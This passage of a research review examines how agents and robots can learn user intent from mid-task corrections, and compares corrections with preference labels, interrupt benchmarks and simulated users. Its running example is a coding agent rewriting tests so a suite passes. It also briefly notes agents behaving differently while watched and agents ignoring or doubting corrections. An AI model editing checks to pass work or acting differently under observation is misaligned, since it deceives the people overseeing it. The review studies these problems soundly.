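The 30% chance that the programmer is watching affects only how to interpret silence. A programmer has to be watching to make a correction, so the same factor of 0.3 multiplies the probability of a correction under every intent and cancels out. A developer can therefore learn from corrections without knowing how closely users were watching. This assumes that attention is unrelated to intent. If people who care about the parser also watch more closely, the fact that someone made a correction is further evidence for "fix the parser only".

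A long silence may mean that the programmer is away, not that they approve. Suppose the agent makes three changes to the tests and hears nothing. A programmer who was away for the first change was probably away for the others. If the developer assumes the programmer was either there for all three or absent for all three, the probability of "fix the parser only" is 0.27, slightly higher than after a single silence. If the developer instead assumes an independent 30% chance that the programmer was watching each change, it falls to 0.19. In this model, even a programmer who would accept any pass has some chance of objecting to each change, so a long silence mostly suggests that the programmer has left, and the agent's beliefs return to where they started as the silence continues.

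When a person can give several kinds of feedback, the kind they choose can also be informative. Jeon and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid with a goal and some lava, where a simulated person could either correct the agent or switch it off. In one layout, every possible correction led through lava, and the person switched the agent off. A learner that took the unused option into account became more confident that lava was bad than one that considered only the shutdown. But when the simulated person chose the kind of feedback at random, assuming a deliberate choice made the learned reward considerably worse. Users of coding agents may well choose by habit, so it would be risky to infer much from a user's choice to stop the agent without typing anything.

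### Late reactions

The formulas above assume that a person reacts to what the agent is about to do, so they can give wrong results when the reaction lags behind the action.

Suppose the programmer looks up only at step 17 and stops the agent, which has finished rewriting the tests and is starting to run them. Both options in the stop formula share every step up to the stop, so those steps, including the rewrite, cannot affect the result. The stop therefore counts as evidence against running the tests, even though running them was harmless.

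Ghosal and colleagues use another formula, in which the person sees the planned trajectory and chooses when to end it:

P(t | r) = exp(β · r(ξ₀:ₜ)) / Σ exp(β · r(ξ₀:ₖ))

Here ξ₀:ₜ is the trajectory up to step t, and the sum runs over every step k at which the person could have stopped the agent. The formula can give worse results when the person reacts late. The programmer could have stopped the agent at step 14 but didn't, so the formula counts the delay as a preference and the rewriting of the tests as something the programmer wanted.

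One remedy is to assume a delay between the robot's mistake and the person's stop. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) relies on earlier evidence that people take about 1 to 2 seconds to notice a mistake and stop the robot. Its system therefore changes only the last few steps of the trajectory before the stop. For those steps, a language model chooses the movement that best fits what the person said from a list of possible movements, and the system records it as the action the robot should have taken.

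A window of a few seconds suits a robot arm better than a coding agent, whose steps can take anywhere from a fraction of a second to several minutes. The wording of the correction is often a better guide. "Leave the tests alone" identifies the files, so a developer can search backwards for the first step where the agent changed them or planned to. "No, stop" gives the developer nothing to search for, so they can only divide the blame among several recent steps.

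### Changes of mind

The choice model can also misclassify a new goal as an earlier error. Perhaps the programmer needed a passing suite for a demonstration that afternoon and didn't care how the agent got it. At step 14, the demonstration was cancelled and the programmer asked for a proper parser fix.

Many models, including REVOIR, assume that the user has one fixed intent throughout the task. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) instead models a hidden intent that can change after every turn and that the agent has to infer from the user's messages. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) sorts such changes into additions, revisions and retractions of a requirement.

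The difference hardly matters for the current task, since the agent should now fix the parser in either case, but it matters a great deal for training. If the programmer changed the goal, a developer who labels step 14 as a mistake will teach the agent to avoid an action that was right at the time. Comparing the correction with the original request can help. A correction that contradicts the request probably reflects a new goal, while one that repeats or clarifies it more likely concerns an error or an unstated preference. This test fails when, as here, the request was compatible with both goals and the log doesn't include the reason for the change.

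### How far a correction applies

Even a correctly understood correction may not apply to the next task. If the programmer later asks the agent to update the tests for a new date format, an agent that has learned "never edit tests" will refuse. Liu, Chen and colleagues give an example from robotics, where "Move to the left" is good advice only when the goal is on the left. They train the robot on the action together with what it observed at the time, so that it can learn when the action is appropriate.

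Liu, Wang and colleagues store the scope of each intent explicitly, as a condition for when it applies, alongside a criterion for whether the agent's work satisfies it. In their example, a user asks for a review of a hair styler and objects when the agent's draft claims a time saving that nobody has measured. The system learns that personal claims should rest on actual experience, and that the agent should leave a placeholder when the time is unknown. This intent applies only to later reviews that contain a personal claim.

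For the parser example, the condition might be "when the task is to fix code that fails its tests". But a single correction can't show whether this is right. "Not in this task", "not when fixing bugs" and "never in this project" all predict the correction at step 14 equally well, so the calculation doesn't change their relative probabilities. Only later tasks, or a question to the user, can show which is right. Until then, the programmer may have to repeat the correction if the rule is too narrow, or the rule may block work the programmer wants if it is too broad.

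### What pushes taught robots

Researchers have tested these ideas most directly with people pushing robot arms. Most robots that work near people treat a push as a disturbance, giving way while the person pushes and then returning to the original plan. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, treat the push as evidence that the plan was wrong. They describe the person's objective as a set of weights θ on features of the movement, such as the cup's height above the table and its tilt. After each push, the robot updates its estimate of the weights:

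θ_new = θ_old + α · [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

Φ adds up the features over a trajectory, ξ_R is the planned trajectory, ξ_H is the trajectory implied by the person's push, and α sets the size of the update. If the push brings the cup closer to the table, the robot gives more weight to staying close to the table and replans the rest of the movement. The rule follows from the choice model after some approximations, including keeping a single best estimate of the weights instead of a probability for every possible set of weights.

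In a study with ten people, a robot arm carried a cup with an objective that was wrong in one respect, so it tilted the cup, carried it too high or passed over a laptop. The researchers showed participants the desired movement and asked them to produce it with as little interaction as possible. When the robot learned from pushes instead of returning to its original plan, people used significantly less force, spent less time correcting it, and got movements closer to the desired one. They rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the robot that didn't learn, but didn't find it any more predictable. Because the researchers chose the desired movement, the results show that pushes can convey a goal the person has clearly in mind, but not how well they reveal preferences that people are still forming.

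A push also changes things by accident. Someone who pulls the cup down may tilt it, and the robot then learns that tilting is good. Losey and colleagues tried a version that updates only the feature that changed most, and compared it with the original in a second study of twelve people. The new version made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and it learned better weights when both the height and the tilt were wrong. When only the height was wrong, it kept the correct tilt but learned the height less accurately. Coding agents probably have a similar problem when a person replaces the agent's patch with their own. The two patches may differ in variable names and comments as well as the part the person cared about, and training on every difference would teach the agent the accidental ones too.

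Several pushes can also belong to a single correction. The update rule treats each push as independent evidence, so it overstates what the robot has learned if the second push only completes the first. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) presents a method that accounts for how successive corrections are connected. In the parser example, if the programmer repeats the correction because the agent was slow to respond, counting it twice raises the probability of "fix the parser only" from 0.53 to 0.73 without any new information.

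### Intents that no candidate covers

All of these methods assume that the agent's list of possible intents includes what the person wants. Suppose the programmer had instead said "don't touch the tests or the parser", because another team owns both and the fix belongs in the code that calls the parser. None of the three intents favours this course. Say it scores 2 points lower than the agent's current course if any pass will do, 3 lower if only a parser fix will do, and 1 lower if speed matters. The standard calculation then raises "finish fast" from 0.20 to 0.42 because the new course loses the fewest points under that intent, even though the correction had nothing to do with speed.

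*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) deals with this by having the robot estimate β as well as the objective. If no candidate explains a correction well, a low β explains it better, and the robot learns less from it. In the example, the correction has an overall probability of 0.13 at β = 1, but 0.50 at β = 0, where the programmer chooses at random. An agent that initially considered the two values equally likely would now put 80% on β = 0, and the probability of "finish fast" would rise only to about 0.25. The drawback is that the same agent would also learn less from the original correction, "leave the tests alone, fix the parser". That correction has a probability of about 0.50 under both values, so the agent would raise the probability of "fix the parser only" to 0.41 instead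 of 0.53.

For a robot arm, Bobu and colleagues estimate β from how efficient the push was:

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here u is the person's push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is how much people dislike effort. If someone pushes mostly sideways and the cup happens to come closer to the table, a much smaller downward push would have brought it just as close, so the person was probably trying to change something else.

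The researchers first recorded single corrections from twelve people and varied which features the robot knew about. The estimated β was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature that the person was correcting. In a separate study, twelve people taught the robot during four tasks. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β brought its final movement significantly closer to the desired one than using a fixed value did. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimated β, but didn't rate the robot as any better at completing the task or understanding how they wanted it done. This is consistent with the method's design, which keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it what the person wants. Bobu and colleagues suggest that in collaborative work,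 a robot with low confidence could stop and ask.

The method fails when a wrong explanation happens to fit. In a related experiment, Bobu and colleagues asked people to demonstrate a movement that kept a cup away from their own bodies, a feature the robot didn't know about. Some movements also stayed clear of a laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. The original parser correction could mislead an agent in the same way. Suppose the programmer said "leave the tests alone, fix the parser" because another team owned the tests. The agent could still interpret this as "fix the parser only", because that reading fits the words well. It would be confident in the wrong conclusion, and might later edit another file that the team owned.

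Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when the agent can consider a wider range of objectives, since one of them will nearly always fit. A language model that writes its own list of candidate intents can produce a plausible explanation for almost any single correction, so a good fit is weak evidence that the explanation is right. Bobu and colleagues propose collecting more corrections from more varied situations, until no wrong explanation fits them all.

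## Whether corrections reveal intent better than preference labels

When one correction fits several explanations, a developer needs more feedback and must decide whether people should spend time correcting agents or comparing finished work. In theory and in simulation, the better choice depends on the conditions. Corrections and comparisons are hard to weigh against each other partly because researchers usually measure feedback by the number of pieces. A sentence typed mid-task and a click on the better of two patches each count as one, though they can differ greatly in what they convey and how much work they take.

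### The case for each

As the parser example showed, a correction helps locate the error and can supply an alternative missing from both sampled patches. If an agent rewrites the tests nine times in ten, both patches rewrite them in 81% of sampled pairs, and a labeler comparing those pairs cannot choose a patch that leaves the tests alone.

Corrections also apply to states the agent reaches. This is a clear advantage over demonstrations, in which a person does the whole task and may never encounter the situations the agent handles badly. It is a smaller advantage over preference labels, because developers can also collect labels on-policy, meaning on outputs from the version of the agent they are training.

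The main argument for preference labels is that a developer can ask annotators to compare any two trajectories, including ones no user would stop. Suppose two patches both repair the parser, one by changing two files and the other by changing three. Most programmers would let either agent finish, so a log of their corrections would not show which patch they prefer.

Developers can also have a robot aim its comparisons at the features it is unsure about, as Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) did in *Asking Smarter Questions*. In simulation, this beat a standard way of choosing comparisons by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, telling people which features to look at improved the learned reward further.

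### Which rewards remain possible

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compare types of feedback by how many reward functions each can rule out. As in the robot-arm studies, the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights w. If the person prefers trajectory ξ⁺ to ξ⁻, the weights must satisfy

w · (Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻)) ≥ 0

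where Φ again adds up the features over a trajectory, but with later steps counting for less. The weights that satisfy every such constraint form the set of rewards still consistent with the feedback. The smaller the set, the more the feedback has revealed.

Suppose the only features that matter in the parser task are how many tests the agent rewrites and how many files it changes. The agent was going to rewrite four tests in one file. After the correction, it rewrites no tests and changes two files. If we ignore the discount for later steps, the correction implies that the programmer minds four rewritten tests at least as much as one extra changed file.

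With two features, the possible weights form a disc, and any single constraint removes half of it. If the programmer later stops the agent from rewriting five tests and asks for the same kind of repair, the second constraint is nearly parallel to the first, so 49% of the disc remains. If a reviewer instead prefers the two-file parser repair to the three-file one, only 21% remains. The label is more informative here because it concerns something the first correction did not determine.

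Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons leave a strictly smaller set than unlimited corrections. In their model, every correction is a comparison between what the agent did and an improved trajectory from the same starting state. Unlimited comparisons therefore provide everything that corrections could, plus comparisons between trajectories with different starting states. The proof needs these extra comparisons, so it applies only where there are at least two starting states and the extra comparisons add information that corrections don't.

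That condition matters for language models because reviewers in ordinary preference training compare two outputs for the same request. They never make the extra comparisons, such as whether a careful patch in one project is better than a hasty one in another. If comparisons must also share a starting state, the two unlimited sets are identical, and the theorem gives labels no advantage. Labels may still have a practical advantage, since real users correct only what they notice and mind.

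Corrections ranked lower in the researchers' test when feedback was limited. In a small grid with two features, the learner received five randomly chosen pieces of feedback of one type. Demonstrations left the smallest set of possible weights, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. The order was the same at every budget from 1 to 20 queries. By 15 to 20 queries, comparisons had nearly caught up with demonstrations, while corrections still left a large set because they kept ruling out similar weights. These comparisons could pair any two trajectories, which gave them more freedom than the usual preference label.

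A smaller set of possible reward weights doesn't always produce a better agent, because some uncertainty about the weights doesn't affect behaviour. Larian and colleagues also trained agents on the learned rewards and tested them on new maps. On maps where touching lava was by far the worst outcome, stops led to better behaviour than comparisons when both came from randomly chosen situations. The stops were concentrated just before the agent entered the lava, whereas two random trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it. Random pairs of patches would probably also miss rare mistakes, such as deleting a database.

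The differences mostly disappeared when an algorithm chose the maps and the queries. On average across the fifty lava maps, agents taught with comparisons or corrections did as well as the best possible policy, and agents taught with stops did slightly worse. The algorithm relies on a teacher who already knows the true reward, so developers can't use it to discover what a user wants. But the result suggests that choosing informative situations can matter more than choosing the type of feedback.

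### Corrections that carry more than one constraint

These results come from small grids, with a teacher who never makes a mistake and a reward that is a weighted sum of a few features. The lava maps used four features, which the researchers designed by hand. A programmer's standards are harder to express this way. For example, the reward can include the rule "Edit a test only if its expected result is wrong" only if somebody has already defined a feature for wrong expected results.

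The assumption that hurts corrections most in a comparison with preference labels is that each correction supplies only one constraint. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) explains why a correction in words can supply more. Someone who tells a robot to move farther from the stove has also chosen that instruction over every other one they could have given. If they had 20 possible instructions, one sentence supplies up to 20 constraints, one against the current trajectory and 19 against the other instructions. All of these constraints are probabilistic, because people don't always mention the most important problem.

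*LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches for good settings in problems such as car design and indoor climate. After each batch of trials, a decision maker answers a question in writing, and a language model turns the answers into preferences between the results so far. Averaged over ten test problems, one written message per round could beat 8 to 16 comparisons per round. The advantage was largest at the start, and comparisons caught up in later rounds.

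A mid-task correction is probably less informative than these messages. The decision maker was a language model with a description of the true objective, so it could explain overall priorities and trade-offs clearly, whereas a programmer who types "fix the parser" is reacting to one mistake. On the other hand, the competing comparisons contained no errors, unlike real preference labels.

Reviewers can also explain their preferences in words. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) combines written reasons with pairwise comparisons, partly because language alone is often too vague to determine a reward. A reviewer who writes "B, because A rewrites the tests" removes much of the ambiguity of a plain label. Some of the apparent advantage of corrections may therefore come from using words rather than from interrupting the agent.

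### Six types of simulated feedback

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) ran a broader test with six types of simulated feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (which assign a value to a group of similar situations) and preferences between descriptions. The ten environments included simulated walking robots, a robot arm and highway driving. For each feedback type, the researchers trained a reward model on about 10,000 examples, then trained an agent on the model's scores.

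To simulate a comparison, they took two segments of up to 50 steps and preferred the one with the higher true reward. To simulate a correction, they returned to the start of a segment, let expert policies act from there, and kept the best result if it scored higher than the original segment. The reward model learned from comparisons and corrections in the same way.

Other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments, and the two kinds of description usually did best. But corrections were not consistently better than comparisons. In the walking environments, reward models trained on corrections agreed less closely with the true reward than those trained on comparisons. In a preliminary test of five feedback types with one simulated robot, corrections produced the worst agent. When the researchers reduced the number of examples in the main experiments, comparisons still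 performed relatively well.

A reward's agreement with the true reward did not reliably predict how well the trained agent performed, so lower agreement is a weaker objection than it sounds. In one environment, agents came close to expert performance using rewards that matched the true ones poorly.

Metz and colleagues simulated human error by adding noise to the true rewards, which mostly reversed preferences between segments of similar quality. Moderate noise usually made the reward models less accurate, but it sometimes improved the agents trained on them, particularly when the feedback consisted of corrections. The researchers suggest that noise made the reward model rely less on very small differences. If so, developers may get better results by giving less weight to corrections that make only a slight improvement.

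Corrections may be weaker partly because of how the researchers generated them. Every preferred segment came from an expert policy, and every rejected one from a policy that was still learning. A reward model could therefore score well by recognising expert behaviour without learning what made it better. Metz and colleagues likewise attribute the lower agreement to the dependence on expert policies. The same risk exists in logs where people replace the agent's patches with their own. Comparing two of the agent's patches avoids it.

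The experiment also used equal numbers of corrections and preference labels without accounting for the effort each would take. Each simulated correction was a complete alternative of up to 50 steps, which a person would need far longer to produce than a choice between two segments. Corrections did not clearly outperform preference labels, even though they would have taken much more human work.

### When people make mistakes

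The most informative type of feedback also depends on how reliably people give it. Ghosal and colleagues compared demonstrations, comparisons and stops by how much each was expected to change a robot's beliefs about the reward. Demonstrations were the most informative when people chose well, but comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when people chose poorly, even if β, the measure of reliability, was the same for both. Someone giving a demonstration chooses among many possible actions, so a careless choice is likely to be uninformative. A comparison limits them to two options, which the robot can select so that either answer is useful.

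The ranking can reverse when people make mistakes. Suppose eight intents are equally likely. A person who always identifies the right one provides 3 bits of information, while a perfect answer to a comparison provides at most 1. If the person identifies the right intent only half the time and otherwise picks one of the other seven at random, they provide about 0.6 bits. A comparison that splits the intents evenly provides about 0.7 bits if the person answers correctly 95% of the time.

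Ghosal and colleagues did not test corrections. A correction in words probably resembles a demonstration in this respect, because the user has to think of the alternative. An experienced programmer can tell that the parser caused the fault, while a beginner may guess wrong but could still recognise which of two finished programs works.

A robot that misjudges people's reliability can also ask for the wrong kind of feedback. In one simulation, people were very unreliable at demonstrations (β = 0.1) and very reliable at comparisons (β = 10). A robot that assumed both were equally reliable (β = 1) chose its questions badly and learned less about the reward. In a small study, seven people gave both types of feedback, using controls that made demonstrations difficult. Estimating each person's reliability improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons,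 which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the robot could choose which type to request. A developer who assumes that corrections and labels are equally reliable could make the same mistake when choosing which to collect.

### Live feedback from real users

The earlier paper *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2023) shows how useful people's feedback on an agent's current behaviour can be. In its experiment, a human leader and a computer-controlled follower played a game in which they collected matching cards. The leader typed instructions and could press a positive or negative button at any time as the follower moved. After each round of games, the researchers retrained the follower on all the feedback so far.

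Over eleven rounds and 46,573 instructions, the share of instructions that the follower carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. To measure how much of this came from people learning to give better instructions, the researchers ran the first and last versions of the follower side by side without telling players which one they had. This time the first version scored 70.4% and the last 83.6%, so about a fifth of the improvement came from the players.

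The buttons had the same timing problem as other live feedback. The researchers assumed a human delay of 0.2 seconds, and only 63.1% of actions received any feedback. Applying later feedback to as many as eight earlier actions raised that share to 82.2%. This made learning slightly faster at first, but the advantage soon disappeared. Including negative feedback mattered more than this change. In the fourth round of a second experiment, an agent trained with negative feedback scored 81.0%, compared with 76.8% for one trained without it.

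The second experiment also compared live feedback with demonstrations from games between two people. The two produced similar accuracy with the same number of additional games, though there were only enough demonstrations for three rounds. Live feedback probably took less human time, since each game needed one person instead of two.

This supports the argument that feedback on states the agent actually reaches is valuable. It does not show that corrections are better than preference labels, because the study had no preference labels and the buttons gave no way to tell the follower what to do instead. The follower was also a small neural network built for one game, and today's language-model agents can use much richer feedback.

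### Information per minute of human effort

If people's time is the main constraint, developers should compare types of feedback by how much each reveals per minute. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026), which studies the choice between exact labels and pairwise preferences on a fixed budget, similarly concludes that whether to include preferences depends on how much information they add relative to their cost. Time is also an incomplete measure of effort. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which concerns robots that work with people, also counts mental load.

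The human time needed for a correction depends on whether time spent watching the agent counts. A user who is already watching for their own reasons spends only a few extra seconds typing. A developer who pays people to supervise agents also pays for the time when nothing goes wrong. In Anthropic's data, newer users interrupted about 5% of turns, and the median turn lasted 45 seconds. At those rates, a paid supervisor would watch for about 15 minutes per interruption. Only about a third of interruptions supplied corrections or missing technical context, so the supervisor would watch for about 47 minutes for each of those. The true figure is probably higher, because a few very long turns would raise the average above the median.

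The time needed to label a preference is easier to predict than the time needed to correct an agent. The reviewer has to understand two finished pieces of work, which might take seconds for two short answers or an hour for two large code changes. Labels and corrections both take longer as agents take on longer tasks, but a reviewer doesn't have to wait while the agent works. Corrections from ordinary use may still be cheap to collect, even if corrections from paid supervisors are not.

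No published study seems to have compared mid-task corrections with preference labels on language-model agents while holding human effort equal. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close, but it studies users' edits to a model's finished response. Each edit provides a text to imitate, a preference for the edited version over the original, and a penalty based on how much the user changed. Each of these signals has weaknesses. For example, imitating the edit works poorly if the user fixed only some of the problems, while the preference is still valid as long as the edit improved the response.

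In tests with simulated users, the researchers trained a separate model on each kind of signal and another on two kinds combined, then chose among the models based on how much the users edited new responses. This worked better than relying on any single signal. But all the signals came from the same edits, so the results can't show whether comparing responses would have been a better use of the users' time.

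### An experiment that could decide the matter

A fair experiment would have to separate the effect of interrupting from the effect of using words. It could do this by randomly assigning people to give one of four types of feedback:

| | Without words | With words |
|---|---|---|
| During the task | Stop the agent | Stop the agent and say what to do instead |
| After the task | Choose the better of two results | Choose the better result and say why |

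All four groups would work with the same agent and have the same total time, including time spent watching. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that researchers can hold time fixed this way. Participants spent 21 minutes with each of two tools for comparing simulated robot behaviour, one that showed pairs and one that let people explore and compare whole groups. The group tool produced better policies in seven of ten sessions, with an average reward about 61% higher. Both tools collected comparisons, so how feedback is collected can matter a great deal even when the type of feedback stays the same.

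For half the tasks, participants would receive a written brief with requirements missing from the agent's instructions. Independent judges could then score the agent against the brief. The other half would be participants' own tasks, because people often discover their preferences only while watching the agent work. Participants would later rate the results of those tasks without knowing how the researchers had trained the agent.

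The researchers should train on each group's feedback with a method that suits it. For corrections in words, one candidate is hindsight distillation, which trains a model to act, without seeing a correction, as it would after seeing it. The final test should use new tasks with nobody watching. It should include both subtle faults that people rarely interrupt and serious mistakes that rarely appear in random pairs, since either kind alone would favour one type of feedback. The researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with different amounts of human time, because the best type of feedback for ten minutes of work may not be the best for a hundred hours.

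If corrections in words revealed intent better than preference labels with reasons when people spent the same total time on each, that would be good evidence that intervening during the task has value of its own. If the two did equally well, developers who pay for feedback would have reason to prefer labels with reasons, since an agent can't avoid those by behaving differently while someone is watching. Corrections from ordinary use could still be worth collecting because they cost the developer little.

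## How well agents act on a correction once it is given

Some methods, such as hindsight distillation, train a model on what it does after it sees a correction. This helps only if the model responds well. Suppose an agent reads "leave the tests alone, fix the parser" and then patches the parser to handle only the failing cases. Training on that response would teach the agent to write narrow patches from the start.

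Researchers have measured how agents respond by interrupting them on purpose and by building simulated users who comment on their work.

### Interrupting web agents

*When Users Change Their Mind* introduces InterruptBench, a benchmark of 165 tasks on self-hosted websites, including a shop, a forum and a map service. For each task, a language model wrote a flawed opening request and a later message that repairs it by adding, revising or retracting a requirement. The researchers checked by hand that an agent would need the later message to get the right answer.

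They first let the agent work on the opening request without interruption. Then they replayed that run to 60% of its length, inserted the message and let the agent continue from there. They measured success by the number of actions the agent took after the interruption:

SR(k) = (1/N) · Σ 1[τᵢ ≤ k]

Here N is the number of tasks, τᵢ is the number of actions the agent took to complete task i after the interruption, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. SR(10) is the share of tasks completed within 10 actions of the interruption. When the interruption added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the six models, reached about 50% after 10 actions and 55% after 30. The other models' success rates also levelled off at around 10 actions, so an agent that had not succeeded by then rarely did later.

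The researchers also used the user's final request to score runs that never received the message. The table gives the strongest and weakest models' final success rates, calculated from the benchmark's task counts.

| Message | Opus 4.5, with message | Opus 4.5, without | Mistral Large 3, with message | Mistral Large 3, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a requirement | 55% | 13% | 22% | 8% |
| Revises a requirement | 54% | 2% | 18% | 2% |
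| Retracts a requirement | 52% | 30% | 19% | 13% |

Revisions give the clearest evidence that agents use corrections, because an agent that ignores a revision almost always fails. Retractions give much weaker evidence. Opus 4.5 got 30% of those tasks right without receiving the retraction, probably because a search with one filter too many can still find the right item.

The benchmark doesn't test agents that have the complete request from the start, so nobody can tell how many of Opus 4.5's failures came from mishandling the message and how many were on tasks it couldn't have done anyway.

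Late messages did not hurt Opus 4.5, which succeeded in 47% of tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four-fifths of the way through. The researchers report that smaller models did worse with late messages, but their results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical at three of the four positions, including the results for individual websites. At least one set is probably a copying error, so the conclusion about smaller models needs checking.

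### Repeating the corrected action

An agent can receive a correction and still act on its old assumptions. In one InterruptBench task, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland. In the failed run, the old starting point stayed in the map's "From" field, and the agent reported times for the wrong route. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a similar problem across tasks, an "access–compliance gap" in which agents may repeat behaviour that a user has already corrected, even when the correction is available to them.

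Small models may fail to act on a correction partly because they copy the failed attempt. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models on failed tool calls. Once the failed call and its error message were in the transcript, the models repeated the call exactly on 19% of items, compared with 0% before. Most of the effect came from having the text of the call in the transcript, and the content of the error message made little difference.

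These were automatic error messages, and larger models may be less prone to copying. Still, the log of a human correction also contains the action the person rejected. A developer who shows a model both the correction and the rejected action should check that the model becomes less likely to take that action.

### Interrupting a model in mid-thought

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, so a message can also arrive while they are still reasoning. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested this on maths and programming problems in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* They recorded a model's full reasoning, cut it between 10% and 90% of the way through, inserted a message and let the model continue. Their main results cover three fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2, because the providers of closed models don't let outsiders insert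 text into the reasoning.

When Wu, Miroyan and colleagues forced models to stop reasoning early, the models often kept reasoning inside the answer, for instance in code comments, which the paper calls reasoning leakage. Some answers grew to ten times their usual length. When a message only demanded a faster answer, models sometimes stopped reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer. This failure, which the paper calls panic, accounted for most of the new errors and lowered accuracy by up to 30% on harder problems.

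Other messages worked more like corrections. The researchers changed a detail of each problem and then supplied the right one partway through, such as a scoring range that starts at 1 instead of 0. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late. In about 80% of the errors, the model doubted the update and kept working on the problem as first given. GPT-OSS showed very little of this self-doubt.

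The format of the test may have caused some of the doubt. The update appeared inside the model's own reasoning, where users' messages don't normally appear, although the instructions had told the model to expect it. The researchers added a short passage, written as if by the model, saying that the update came from the user. This removed the loss on the two easier sets of maths problems and reduced it on the harder maths and the programming problems. Sending the update as an ordinary user message also worked better than inserting it without the extra passage.

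Claude Code delivers users' messages between steps, so the agent probably doubts corrections there less than the models doubted these updates. Such doubt would still matter for training, because a method that learns from the model's reasoning after a correction could reinforce reasoning that dismisses the correction.

### Simulated users

A developer can't test a new agent with the corrections from an old session, because the new agent may not make the same mistakes. Two benchmarks from June 2026 instead use a language model to play the user.

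Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built the 109 tasks in *SWE-Together* from 11,260 recorded coding sessions, with SWE-chat as the largest source. Each time the agent finishes a turn, a simulated user receives a summary of what the agent did, said and changed. It also has a description of what the original user wanted and when that user stepped in, and a record of its own earlier decisions. By default it stays silent, but it can send a message that asks a question, redirects the agent, adds a requirement or points to something outside the conversation. In the parser task, it might object to edited tests, but only if the new agent had edited them.

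A separate model judges the finished code against a fixed list of goals. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 63% of the time and MiniMax-2.7, the weakest of seven models, passed 40%. The original users' own final code passed only about 78% of the time, partly because the goals include things that code can't show, such as explaining a change. Opus 4.8 also drew the fewest corrections, averaging 1.38 per task compared with 2.17 for MiniMax-2.7, where a hint counts as a fifth of a correction. Across the seven models, those that drew more corrections tended to pass less often (a correlation of −0.92). This is mostly because weaker agents give the user more to object to, so it doesn't show how well any agent responds to a correction.

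*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) starts from 75 fully specified tasks in existing benchmarks. Its simulated user knows the specification but opens with a vague request, then inspects the agent's files and reveals further requirements one at a time, in the terse style of SWE-chat's "expert nitpickers". Many of the user's messages are phrased as corrections even though the agent could not have known the requirement. In one session, the user complained that a set of counters was "still off" and only then listed the six it wanted.

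Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when it had the full specification from the start, but 26.7% with the simulated user. GPT-5.5 dropped from 48.0% to 24.7%. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* likewise found substantial drops across model families when users revealed or changed their intent during a conversation.

Failure to follow corrections explains only part of the drop in SWE-INTERACT. Raghavendra and colleagues also tested a neutral user, which gave the agent the requirements when asked. When the same model played both users, Opus 4.8 solved only 29.3% of tasks with the neutral user, compared with 22.7% with the nitpicker. So most of the loss appeared even without a long series of corrections. Some details may have been lost when the user relayed the requirements, or the extra planning and reporting steps may have hindered the agent.

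The researchers also had a model label the causes of failure in 287 failed runs. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels, while misunderstandings and bad assumptions made up 14%. In another 12%, the simulated user had never mentioned the requirement, so the agent was not at fault. A forgotten requirement was one the user had stated in an earlier turn but the agent never implemented, so training on the agent's response to that turn would not teach it the requirement.

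### How closely simulated corrections match real ones

Simulated users can be hard to tell from real ones. Wu, Zhao and colleagues showed four people pairs of sessions and asked which one came from a real user. The participants picked the simulated session 46% of the time, which is not reliably different from guessing.

A stricter test is whether the simulator says what the real user said at the same moment. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) gave simulators the conversation up to each real reply and had a language model rate how similar the simulator's next message was to the real one, from 0 to 100. The SWE-Together simulator scored 51.3, even though its instructions contained the real user's later messages word for word. An adapted version of the SWE-INTERACT simulator scored 35.0, and the paper's own simulator scored 53.2.

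Kim and colleagues also tested whether simulated users react to the right mistakes. They replayed 89 sessions with two agents, one told to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and the other told to avoid them, and compared how much of the work each completed and how many messages each needed. The second agent should win clearly if the simulated users react to the right mistakes. It won 55.6% of the comparisons with the SWE-Together simulator and 50.6% with the SWE-INTERACT simulator, neither significantly better than chance. It won 66.3% with the researchers' own simulator, which tracks what the user wanted and when each request applies.

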